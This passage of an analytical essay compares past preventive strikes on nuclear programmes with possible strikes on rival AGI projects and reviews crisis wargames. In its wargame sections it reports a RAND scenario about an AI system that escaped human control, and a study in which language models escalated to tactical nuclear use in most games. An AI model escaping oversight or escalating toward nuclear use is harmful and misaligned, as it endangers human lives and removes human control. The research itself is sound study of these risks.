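Fear of annihilation was probably not enough on its own to make Israel attack, or it would have done so years earlier. By 2025 Iran's stockpile was larger, so waiting looked more dangerous than in 2012, and attacking looked less risky. In 2024 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had armed partly to deter such an attack, and had damaged Iran's air defences. The two countries had also exchanged direct fire twice that year, which gave them the history of violent conflict that was missing in 2012.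 Israel also had an American president willing to join the attack.

Prospect theory might also explain part of the timing. The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 may have made Israeli leaders less willing to live with a danger they had tolerated for years. Their view of the loss would then have changed, even though Netanyahu's language stayed much the same. The military changes happened over the same period, so the two effects are hard to separate.

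Iran also comes closest to a case of follow-through, an attack that carries out a threat after the target has defied it. President Trump had given Iran sixty days to reach a nuclear agreement, and Israel attacked on the sixty-first day. American bombers struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan nine days later.

The retaliation was painful but limited. Iran fired several hundred ballistic missiles at Israel, killing about thirty people, and attacked an American base in Qatar without causing casualties. Trump said the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme had "obliterated" it, but a leaked early report from the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a delay of a few months, and American officials later put the delay at around two years. In *Historic Victory Achieved in 12 Days of Operation Rising Lion*, Netanyahu (2025) said that Israel had removed the threat of nuclear annihilation.

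### What followed in Iran

Iran shut inspectors out of the bombed sites, and the IAEA lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (November 2025). Inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost every day before the attack, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment facility at Isfahan on the day Israel attacked.

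On 28 February 2026, eight months after Netanyahu had declared the threat removed, Israel and the United States attacked again. He said the new operation would "remove the existential threat to Israel", according to Israel National News. The opening attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. This time Iran attacked American allies across the Persian Gulf and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Years earlier, Fuhrmann had listed the strait's closure as a consequence that American officials would have to consider.

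A memorandum in June 2026 was supposed to end the war. According to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), the draft that American officials read to reporters required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief. The ceasefire collapsed in July. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the United Nations Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

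By November, inspectors still could not say where the uranium was. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) describes regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran is thought to keep its most enriched material. Nobody outside Iran knows whether the enrichment facility there survived.

The war has also hurt the attackers. At the start of December, oil cost well over 30 per cent more than before the war, an American naval blockade was still in place, and ships were still coming under attack, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. The Republicans lost control of Congress in November, and Vice President JD Vance blamed the war. Voters could see the price of fuel but not whether the attacks had prevented an Iranian bomb.

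Trump told reporters that he would "do it again", because in the long term an attack was "the only answer". He may be right that Iran would otherwise have built a bomb, but nobody can know. Iran shows why p, the chance that an attack averts the loss, is hard to judge even afterwards. The first attack destroyed buildings and machines, but it also left outsiders knowing much less about the programme. By 1 December, Trump was saying that he no longer wanted an agreement, as Business Standard's *US no longer seeking agreement with Iran, wants end to war* reports, and three days later he said that new Israeli attacks would "make sense". A leader who attacks to escape a loss may face the same loss a year later, with less information and more to lose by trying again.

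### American restraint towards the Soviet Union

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. It did not attack the Soviet programme in those years, or in the next five, when its lead was large but shrinking.

American officials described the coming loss in extreme terms. NSC 68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, said the issues involved the "fulfillment or destruction not only of this Republic but of civilization itself". It projected that the Soviet Union would have about 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, enough to damage the United States severely in a surprise attack.

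Some Americans considered preventive war against the Soviet Union. In 1950 Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week if someone gave him the order. The air force suspended him. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wondered, in a memorandum to his secretary of state, whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best available moment. Less than a year later he said publicly that he would not seriously listen to anyone who proposed preventive war.

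NSC 68 rejected a surprise atomic attack on the Soviet Union on practical and moral grounds. It predicted that an attack would not by itself make Moscow surrender, and that Soviet troops could still take most of Europe and Asia. It also predicted that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

American leaders were less tempted to attack than prospect theory would lead one to expect, given that the decline they faced seemed severe and close. But they did not have to regard it as a certain loss. They could build more weapons, strengthen their allies and hope that the Soviet government would never use its bombs. Waiting was a gamble with a good chance of success, so prospect theory gives much less reason to expect an attack.

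### The Chinese programme, twice

President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. Fuhrmann reports that Kennedy's officials considered options including attacking Chinese facilities with tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

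Lyndon Johnson took office that November and became less and less inclined to attack. In September 1964 his senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack its nuclear facilities without provocation. China tested one a month later.

The political scientist Rachel Whitlark's explanation is that leaders arrive in office with different beliefs about nuclear weapons, as summarised in a Carnegie Endowment review (2018). Kennedy was pessimistic about the spread of the bomb, whereas Johnson was optimistic that the United States could manage a nuclear-armed China. Whitlark's *All Options on the Table* extends the argument to other American presidents and to three Israeli prime ministers.

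Her explanation competes with prospect theory. If Kennedy expected a Chinese bomb to do more harm than Johnson did, he had a reason to consider an attack even if he weighed gains and losses evenly. A study in Johnson's State Department had concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of attacking China's nuclear programme. This lower estimate of L required no change in anyone's reference point.

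An attack in 1964 might also have failed to stop China's first bomb. American analysts expected the bomb to use plutonium and thought China would probably test it after the end of the year. It used enriched uranium, and China tested it in October. If officials had ordered an attack on the suspected plutonium plant, they might have believed it had succeeded until the test.

Five years later the Soviet Union considered the same target. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March 1969, and that August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear sites. The diplomat argued that an attack would remove the Chinese threat for decades and discredit Mao. By then China had a small number of nuclear weapons, including hydrogen bombs, but few could have reached Soviet cities.

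Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister favoured a massive attack on China, while other officers feared an endless war with a country too large to defeat. The United States did not encourage an attack. Historians still disagree about whether Moscow seriously meant to attack or only wanted to frighten China into talks. The threat did frighten Chinese leaders, who left Beijing that October in case of an attack, and the two governments began border negotiations. China kept its nuclear weapons, and the threat achieved something only because Moscow demanded much less than disarmament.

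### North Korea in 1994

In 1994 the United States came closer to attacking. North Korea had announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in May it began removing spent fuel from its Yongbyon reactor despite American warnings. The fuel contained enough plutonium for several bombs.

William Perry, the secretary of defence, later wrote that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". His department had a plan to bomb Yongbyon, and he was highly confident that the strike would destroy the facility without spreading radiation. South Korea had considered raiding the same site in 1991.

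An attack on Yongbyon could have led North Korea to retaliate against the Seoul area, which was within range of thousands of its artillery pieces. American commanders told President Clinton that a war could cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first three months. American intelligence agencies also thought North Korea might already have one or two bombs, which the attack would not have destroyed.

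Clinton pursued sanctions first and prepared to send more troops. Former president Jimmy Carter then went to Pyongyang and obtained an offer to freeze the programme, which led to an agreement in October 1994. The agreement broke down in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Clinton's restraint delayed the North Korean bomb by about a decade, longer than most estimates of the delay from the 2025 bombing of Iran.

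### Comparing attacks with restraint

Leaders seldom recorded a numerical chance of success, so the third column below is a rough judgement based on the number of targets and what planners said.

| Decision | What leaders said they would lose | Chance of destroying the programme | Target's ability to retaliate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | National survival | High: one main reactor | Limited by war with Iran | Attack |
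| Israel and Syria, 2007 | National survival | High: one reactor | Moderate: missiles | Attack |
| United States and Syria, 2007 | Little of comparable weight | High: the same reactor | Low against the United States itself | Refusal |
| Israel and Iran, 2025 | National survival | Partial: many sites, some deep underground | Considerable, but weaker than before | Attack |
| United States and Soviet Union, to 1954 | The republic and civilisation | Low without a long war | Severe: invasion of Europe, then atomic bombs | Restraint |
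| United States and China, 1963–64 | A grave danger to Kennedy, less so to Johnson | Uncertain: doubts about which sites mattered | Moderate: a war in Asia | Restraint |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Long-term security | Uncertain, probably only a delay | Severe: a vast army and some nuclear weapons | Restraint |
| United States and North Korea, 1994 | Security, enough to risk war | High for Yongbyon, not for any hidden bombs | Severe: artillery near Seoul | Negotiation |

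Leaders who attacked and leaders who held back both spoke of grave losses. All three attackers spoke of survival, but so did American officials who left the Soviet programme alone, and Netanyahu used much the same words in 2012, when Israel did not attack Iran, as in 2025, when it did. Fear of a grave loss may be necessary for a peacetime attack on a nuclear programme, since every leader here who attacked claimed it, but it is clearly not enough.

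Feasibility also fails to distinguish the programmes that were attacked from those that were spared, because American planners thought strikes would destroy both the Syrian and the North Korean reactors. The target's ability to retaliate distinguishes them better. Israel attacked countries whose retaliation it thought it could bear. In three of the five decisions against attacking, the target could have inflicted enormous losses. The clearest exception is Bush's refusal to bomb Syria, where retaliation was a smaller worry but the United States also had much less to lose by waiting.

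Expected-value reasoning predicts this pattern, in which states attack when they fear a great loss and expect consequences they can bear. Prospect theory is also consistent with it, since leaders who overweight a small chance of catastrophe would be especially reluctant to attack a nuclear power. Leaders' own estimates of the odds could distinguish the two theories, but they are usually missing. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann cites fear of international condemnation as one reason, but a few lines of later testimony cannot show how she weighed that fear against the threat of a Pakistani bomb.

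The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of retaliation. Leaders who decided not to attack have a reason to stress how dangerous an attack would have been, just as leaders who attacked have a reason to stress the threat. Inferring motives from such statements is circular in the same way as inferring a loss frame from a decision to gamble.

### Which decisions left a record

An air raid is hard to hide, but a decision not to attack is known only if someone wrote it down and the document was released. If a leader dismissed the idea in a single conversation, there may be no record of it. The United States has opened more of its nuclear files than China, Israel or Russia, so cases of American restraint make up half of the table.

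Gaps in the record of spared programmes make attacks look more common than they were. According to Belfer Center research, states have often considered using force against a rival's nuclear programme but have rarely done so. The gaps could also make fear seem less important to the decision than it is. If governments keep files mainly on programmes that frighten them, the recorded cases of restraint will be full of language about losses, and the cases without it will be missing.

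Governments conceal covert sabotage, victims may mistake it for a fault, and a data set of armed attacks leaves most of it out. The nuclear cases therefore give the least information about sabotage, which seems the most likely kind of strike on an AI project.

### What carries over to AI

Strikes on AI projects would probably share some features with these cases. Israel attacked Osiraq and Iraq attacked Iran's Bushehr power plant, although both were civilian projects, because outsiders could not be sure they would stay civilian. A commercial data centre raises the same doubt. An attacked AI company might also continue in secret, as Iraq did, and the attacker could then lose sight of a project it had been able to watch.

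The nuclear record also shows the timing problem described earlier for AI. The attacks that delayed a nuclear programme most effectively came well before it was close to a weapon, when they were also hardest to justify. But governments are more tempted to attack later. Research from the Rising Powers Initiative finds that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to nuclear weapons, then drops sharply once it has them.

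The largest difference is that the leading AI powers already have nuclear weapons, which none of the three countries that Israel attacked had. Fuhrmann's survey includes one attack on a nuclear-armed state's nuclear facilities, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1991 Gulf War and they landed nowhere near it. The two superpower debates and the Soviet deliberations of 1969 are therefore better guides than the better-known Israeli raids to whether America or China would bomb a rival's AI project. All of them ended without a strike.

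The attackers were also not falling behind in the technology they attacked. Israel is widely believed to be the only nuclear-armed state in the Middle East, and it was trying to keep that position. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that a state defending a monopoly is the more likely attacker. But a monopoly does not always lead to an attack, since the United States let the Soviet Union end its nuclear monopoly in 1949 without attacking. These cases offer even less support for the idea that a trailing state would bomb the leader.

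Spreading an AI project across several sites would make it harder to stop. Suppose an attack must destroy every site to succeed and has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one. With one site, as at Osiraq, the chance of success is 90 per cent. With six sites, the number Fuhrmann lists for Iran, it falls to 53 per cent if the outcomes are independent. A 30 per cent chance of a secret seventh site that would keep the programme going lowers it to 37 per cent.

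An AI project might be more or less vulnerable than a nuclear programme, depending on its stage. While it is training a very large model, it may depend on a few enormous data centres, and destroying one could cause a long delay. A finished model is much easier to duplicate than uranium, and once the project has copied it elsewhere, bombing those data centres accomplishes little.

Uranium is also easier to measure than progress in AI. Inspectors could state Iran's stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram, they knew how much enrichment a weapon needs, and a nuclear test would have been unmistakable. Even so, governments disagreed about how close Iran was to a bomb, and American analysts were wrong about both the date of China's first test and the material used in it. A rival's AI project has no stockpile that outsiders can weigh, so a leader would have more reason to doubt that the loss was certain.

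The size of the loss may also differ. Fuhrmann cites research on more than 200 threats between 1918 and 2001, which found that nuclear-armed states were no more likely than others to succeed in coercing their adversaries. Leaders who expected nuclear blackmail may have overestimated what they stood to lose. Fear of AGI could also prove exaggerated, but nuclear weapons are mainly useful for deterring attacks, while a technology that produced a decisive strategic advantage would be useful for much more.

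Finally, Israel gave no public ultimatum before it attacked Iraq or Syria, and surprise helped both raids succeed. Under MAIM, a government gives up that surprise by announcing its threat. The rival then has time to copy its models, spread out its computers and strengthen its defences. By the time the rival crosses the line, an attack may be harder to carry out and less likely to work than if the government had never made the threat.

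## Exercises and simulations of AGI crises

The nuclear cases show how leaders responded to a different technology. To learn how people might respond to a rival's AGI, researchers have run simulated crises with officials and experts and recorded what they recommended. These exercises are the closest anyone has come to observing the decision to strike, but none of them centres on a rival that has already defied a threat. In August 2026 CNAS was still urging American policymakers to run an exercise on the circumstances in which their government would act to prevent a Chinese AGI.

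### A Chinese programme to reach AGI in 12 months

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. Participants discuss a crisis with a simulated national security adviser, consider options from their staffs, and recommend a course of action to the president. In the first turn, intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asks the US government for help after crossing a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI.

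Participants' recommendations depended on their beliefs about AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold back China's progress or speed up America's. Participants who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

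Countering China's progress could mean anything from export controls to sabotage. In their main findings, Predd and colleagues do not say how many participants recommended sabotage or open attack. The measures they mention are much milder, such as investing in AI companies, relaxing energy regulation and giving the companies access to classified data. The exercise therefore shows which beliefs accompanied aggressive recommendations, but not how often those recommendations included a strike.

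Expected-value reasoning predicts the same division. In the earlier bombing example, a strike that caused a loss of 15 units was worthwhile for someone who put the chance of domination at 40 per cent. For someone who put it at 20 per cent, the strike would remove only 10 units of expected loss, so it was not worthwhile. Participants could therefore disagree about a strike because they disagreed about AGI, as Burdette and Demelash would expect, even if none of them were in a loss frame. Some participants may also have found the idea of a first-mover advantage convincing because they already wanted to confront China.

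Participants also questioned the technical claims and wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give a lasting advantage. People who ask for this information do not yet regard the loss as certain, so prospect theory gives little reason to expect them to gamble. But RAND designed the series partly to find out what information officials would want. Girven, who works on the series, describes its goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

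In the second turn, the United States, which had feared losing the race, learns that it may have won. Prospect theory suggests that participants might then become more cautious about attacking, because they have less to recover and more to protect. Comparing the two turns would not test this properly, because participants also learn in the second turn that AGI may already exist. Those who had doubted the Chinese timetable would have reason to take it more seriously.

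### How RAND runs its exercises

According to Girven, RAND had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios by late 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a companion report with the same main title, explains the method and reports four runs of another scenario, Robot Insurgency. Each session lasts two hours and requires no preparation. Participants represent the interests of an office, such as secretary of state, but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

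Seventeen of the 50 participants in Robot Insurgency were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied between sessions. All 11 members of one group were current or former officials, while another group had one official, two senior analysts and nine junior ones. RAND looked for officials who worked on AI or had shown an interest in it, but a real crisis would also involve ministers and generals who had hardly thought about AGI before.

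In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and participants do not at first know who is responsible. They said an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should respond forcefully enough to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If the attacker was instead an AI system that had escaped human control, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to contain it.

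The risks of covert sabotage also depend on whether it kills anyone. An attack that corrupts a training run might kill nobody and pass for a software fault. But if malicious code spread to power or water systems and people died, the victim might treat the sabotage as an act of war.

Participants said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive and preventive measures. In the earlier calculations, uncertainty about a loss made a strike less attractive, because the leader could hope that the loss would never come. The two results are compatible because the calculations held the average loss constant, whereas in the exercise the possibility of more attacks also raised the expected harm from doing nothing. That gives even a leader who maximizes expected value a reason to act.

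RAND's format is also limited for studying escalation because all the participants sit on the same American committee and the scenario determines the rival's actions. Participants can discuss how China might retaliate, but there is no Chinese team to respond in ways they didn't expect.

### Intelligence Rising

The Intelligence Rising games have opposing teams, typically two playing the American and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) presents three facilitators' lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Teams choose their actions at the same time and can keep some of them secret. Each team has a budget and scores for military, cyber and diplomatic power, and a facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in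 the game is "radically transformative AI", a category that includes AGI.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in "quite a few games", the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from reaching this technology. In their example, China and Tencent launch a cyber operation to halt Alphabet's research or steal the results. Military force rarely mattered before the end of the game, except around Taiwan. In about a third of the most recent games, the Chinese team invaded the island, mainly to control computing power. A few games included the use of nuclear weapons.

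It is hard to estimate from this account how often players attacked. The facilitators say in their summary that races "often" split the players into national blocs and that the losing bloc then takes military action. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments falling behind "sometimes" did so. The facilitators relied on their memories, some client reports and record forms they had filled in for only 17 of the 43 games. Their example of an attack is a cyber operation, so the "military actions" in the summary may include sabotage.

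The facilitators came to think that a government would feel justified in attacking a rival that was about to deploy the technology without having agreed to respect other states' autonomy. They therefore consider such agreements critical, which supports Patell and Guest's case for reassurance. But reassurance may be difficult. In the games, teams rarely agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and when they did, at least one team usually broke the agreement.

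When American companies raced each other and neglected safety, the Chinese team sometimes used force to stop them. Such an attack can come from fear of an uncontrolled AI rather than fear of losing rank. Recording only that the trailing side attacked would not distinguish between these motives.

### Why attacks are cheaper at the end of a game

Attacks by the trailing side tend to come late in Intelligence Rising, which may have more to do with the rules than with players' psychology. Suppose a rival has a 90 per cent chance of winning in the last turn, a team would lose 100 units if the rival won, and an attack has a 10 per cent chance of preventing that win. Attacking reduces the team's expected loss by 9 units. A real leader would refuse if retaliation and its consequences were likely to do more harm than that, but a player whose game is about to finish has little to fear from retaliation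 and may as well attack.

The rules include outcomes in which everyone loses, so players have some reason to avoid a catastrophe. Still, an attack late in a game can be the best move for a player who weighs gains and losses equally. Root's formal model also results in mutual sabotage without assuming loss aversion.

Players' behaviour on safety also suggests that the rules strongly influenced them. Many knew a good deal about the dangers of AI, and in almost every game the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced system a chance to wait. Yet no team delayed because of an immediate safety concern. It seems unlikely that all these players would take the same risk with real lives, so their willingness to attack may not reflect their real attitudes either.

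The players were not representative of governments. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. Most of the other groups came from universities, training courses, think tanks and AI companies, and the list has no category for government officials. Some games were online, but none of the in-person games took place in China. The Chinese team's moves may therefore reflect how people in Britain and the United States imagine the Chinese government would behave.

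The facilitators designed the game, decided the outcomes of players' actions and interpreted the results, and they acknowledge that this could bias their conclusions. They also say that running the games made them much more worried about a war over AI. Their worry adds little evidence beyond the games themselves, which start from the assumption that AI will transform the world.

### Language models in nuclear crises

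Language models can play through far more crises than human groups can, and researchers can see the reasons they give at every turn. In a King's College London study, Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of fictional nuclear powers. There were only 21 games, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes this result less precisely, saying that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time".

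No model surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent, however badly it was losing. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated much further when it was about to lose at a fixed deadline.

The model gambled to avoid a defeat that was certain and close, which looks like the behaviour prospect theory predicts. But a fixed end point also makes retaliation less important, as it does in Intelligence Rising, so a player that cared only about its chance of winning would also take a desperate risk in the last turn. Only changing the frame while holding everything else fixed could separate the two explanations, as with the bargaining games played for money.

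Even a clear result from a language model would be weak evidence about how human leaders would behave. A model has no country, family or career at risk. Its training data includes novels and strategic writing, where crises often escalate because escalation makes a more interesting story. The data may also include descriptions of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, and the model may simply reproduce the pattern they found. Small changes in the instructions can affect the model's decisions as much as the details of the crisis do.

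In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave teams drawn from 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate similar teams. The models and the experts agreed considerably in their broad choices but differed in many individual actions. When the models simulated discussions, the participants agreed with each other far too readily. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices, so such a simulation is unlikely to show how a particular president would respond to a loss.

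Human players have also been much less willing than the models to use nuclear weapons. In a 2018 article, Reid Pauly studied records of American war games from the Cold War and found that the officials and experts who played them were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Those games differed from Payne's in many ways, so the contrast does not measure how much more aggressive the models are, but it does make the 95 per cent figure a poor guide to what people would do.

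Jaffer and Jones (2024), in *Artificial Instinct*, gave the same simulated Taiwan Strait crisis to two mock committees of the National Security Council, one made up of people and the other run by GPT-4. Because there was only one human committee, nobody can tell whether a difference in the committees' decisions came from its members being human or from which people were chosen.

A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that leaders would neither hand a nuclear decision to a machine nor follow its advice against their own judgement. If so, the models' choices would not matter directly. The commentary also suggests that deadlines would affect people, because leaders under time pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. Several of the most dangerous proposals in the Cuban missile crisis came in the first days, and Kennedy's advisers later dropped them. This effect does not depend on a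 loss frame, so a leader who rushed to strike before a rival's AGI was ready might simply have had too little time to think.

### Separating a loss frame from high stakes

None of the human exercises on AI described here appears to have assigned gain and loss frames at random. Smith and colleagues gave all their groups essentially the same scenario, with small improvements between sessions. In Two Moonshots, participants brought their own views about AGI. In Intelligence Rising, teams fell behind during play, when other things had gone wrong for them too. An aggressive player could have felt a loss more strongly, believed the stakes were higher, or both.

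Crisis games can be run as experiments. In 2023 Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer reported on a nuclear crisis game with 580 players. They varied whether a team could disrupt the enemy's nuclear command systems with a cyberattack, and whether its own systems were vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Fear of being vulnerable gave teams no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from teams that had a cyber weapon and were overconfident in it, because they planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's forces.

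For a strike on an AI project, this suggests that confidence in p, the chance that an attack works, may be more dangerous than fear of the rival. But the game did not vary reference points, and its players faced a vulnerability that might never matter rather than a rival who was sure to overtake them, so it does not rule out a loss frame as a cause of attacks.

RAND's two-turn format would suit an experiment on whether groups carry out their threats. In the first turn, the group would decide whether to threaten a strike and where to draw the line. In the second, the rival would cross it. All groups would receive the same estimates of the outcomes of striking and waiting. Half would read a briefing that compared those outcomes with the present balance of power, and half would read one that treated the rival's AGI as the baseline. Each participant would also estimate the chances that the strike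 would work and that the rival would dominate, so that researchers could check whether the wording had changed these beliefs as well.

Six sessions would not be enough. If three groups received each briefing, and three of the six were going to recommend a strike whatever they read, all three would receive the loss briefing by chance one time in twenty. Fifty-two sessions would help, but if the loss briefing raised the share of groups recommending a strike from 30 to 50 per cent, the experiment would still have only about a one in three chance of detecting the effect.

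Asking participants for private recommendations before the discussion would provide much more information. Girven reports more than 1,400 player-hours of exercises, or about 700 individual responses if each session lasts two hours. If each response came from a different person, an experiment would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in individual support for a strike from 30 to 40 per cent. Researchers could then compare the private answers with the group's final recommendation to see whether discussion strengthened or weakened the effect.

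Such an experiment could show that a loss frame changes what people recommend, but its players would face no real retaliation. They might be bolder than a president because nobody will die, or more cautious because they don't want colleagues to see them start a war. Random assignment would not remove these influences, but if they were equally strong under both briefings, the difference between the groups would still measure the frame's effect. Even then, the share of players recommending a strike would not predict what a government would do.
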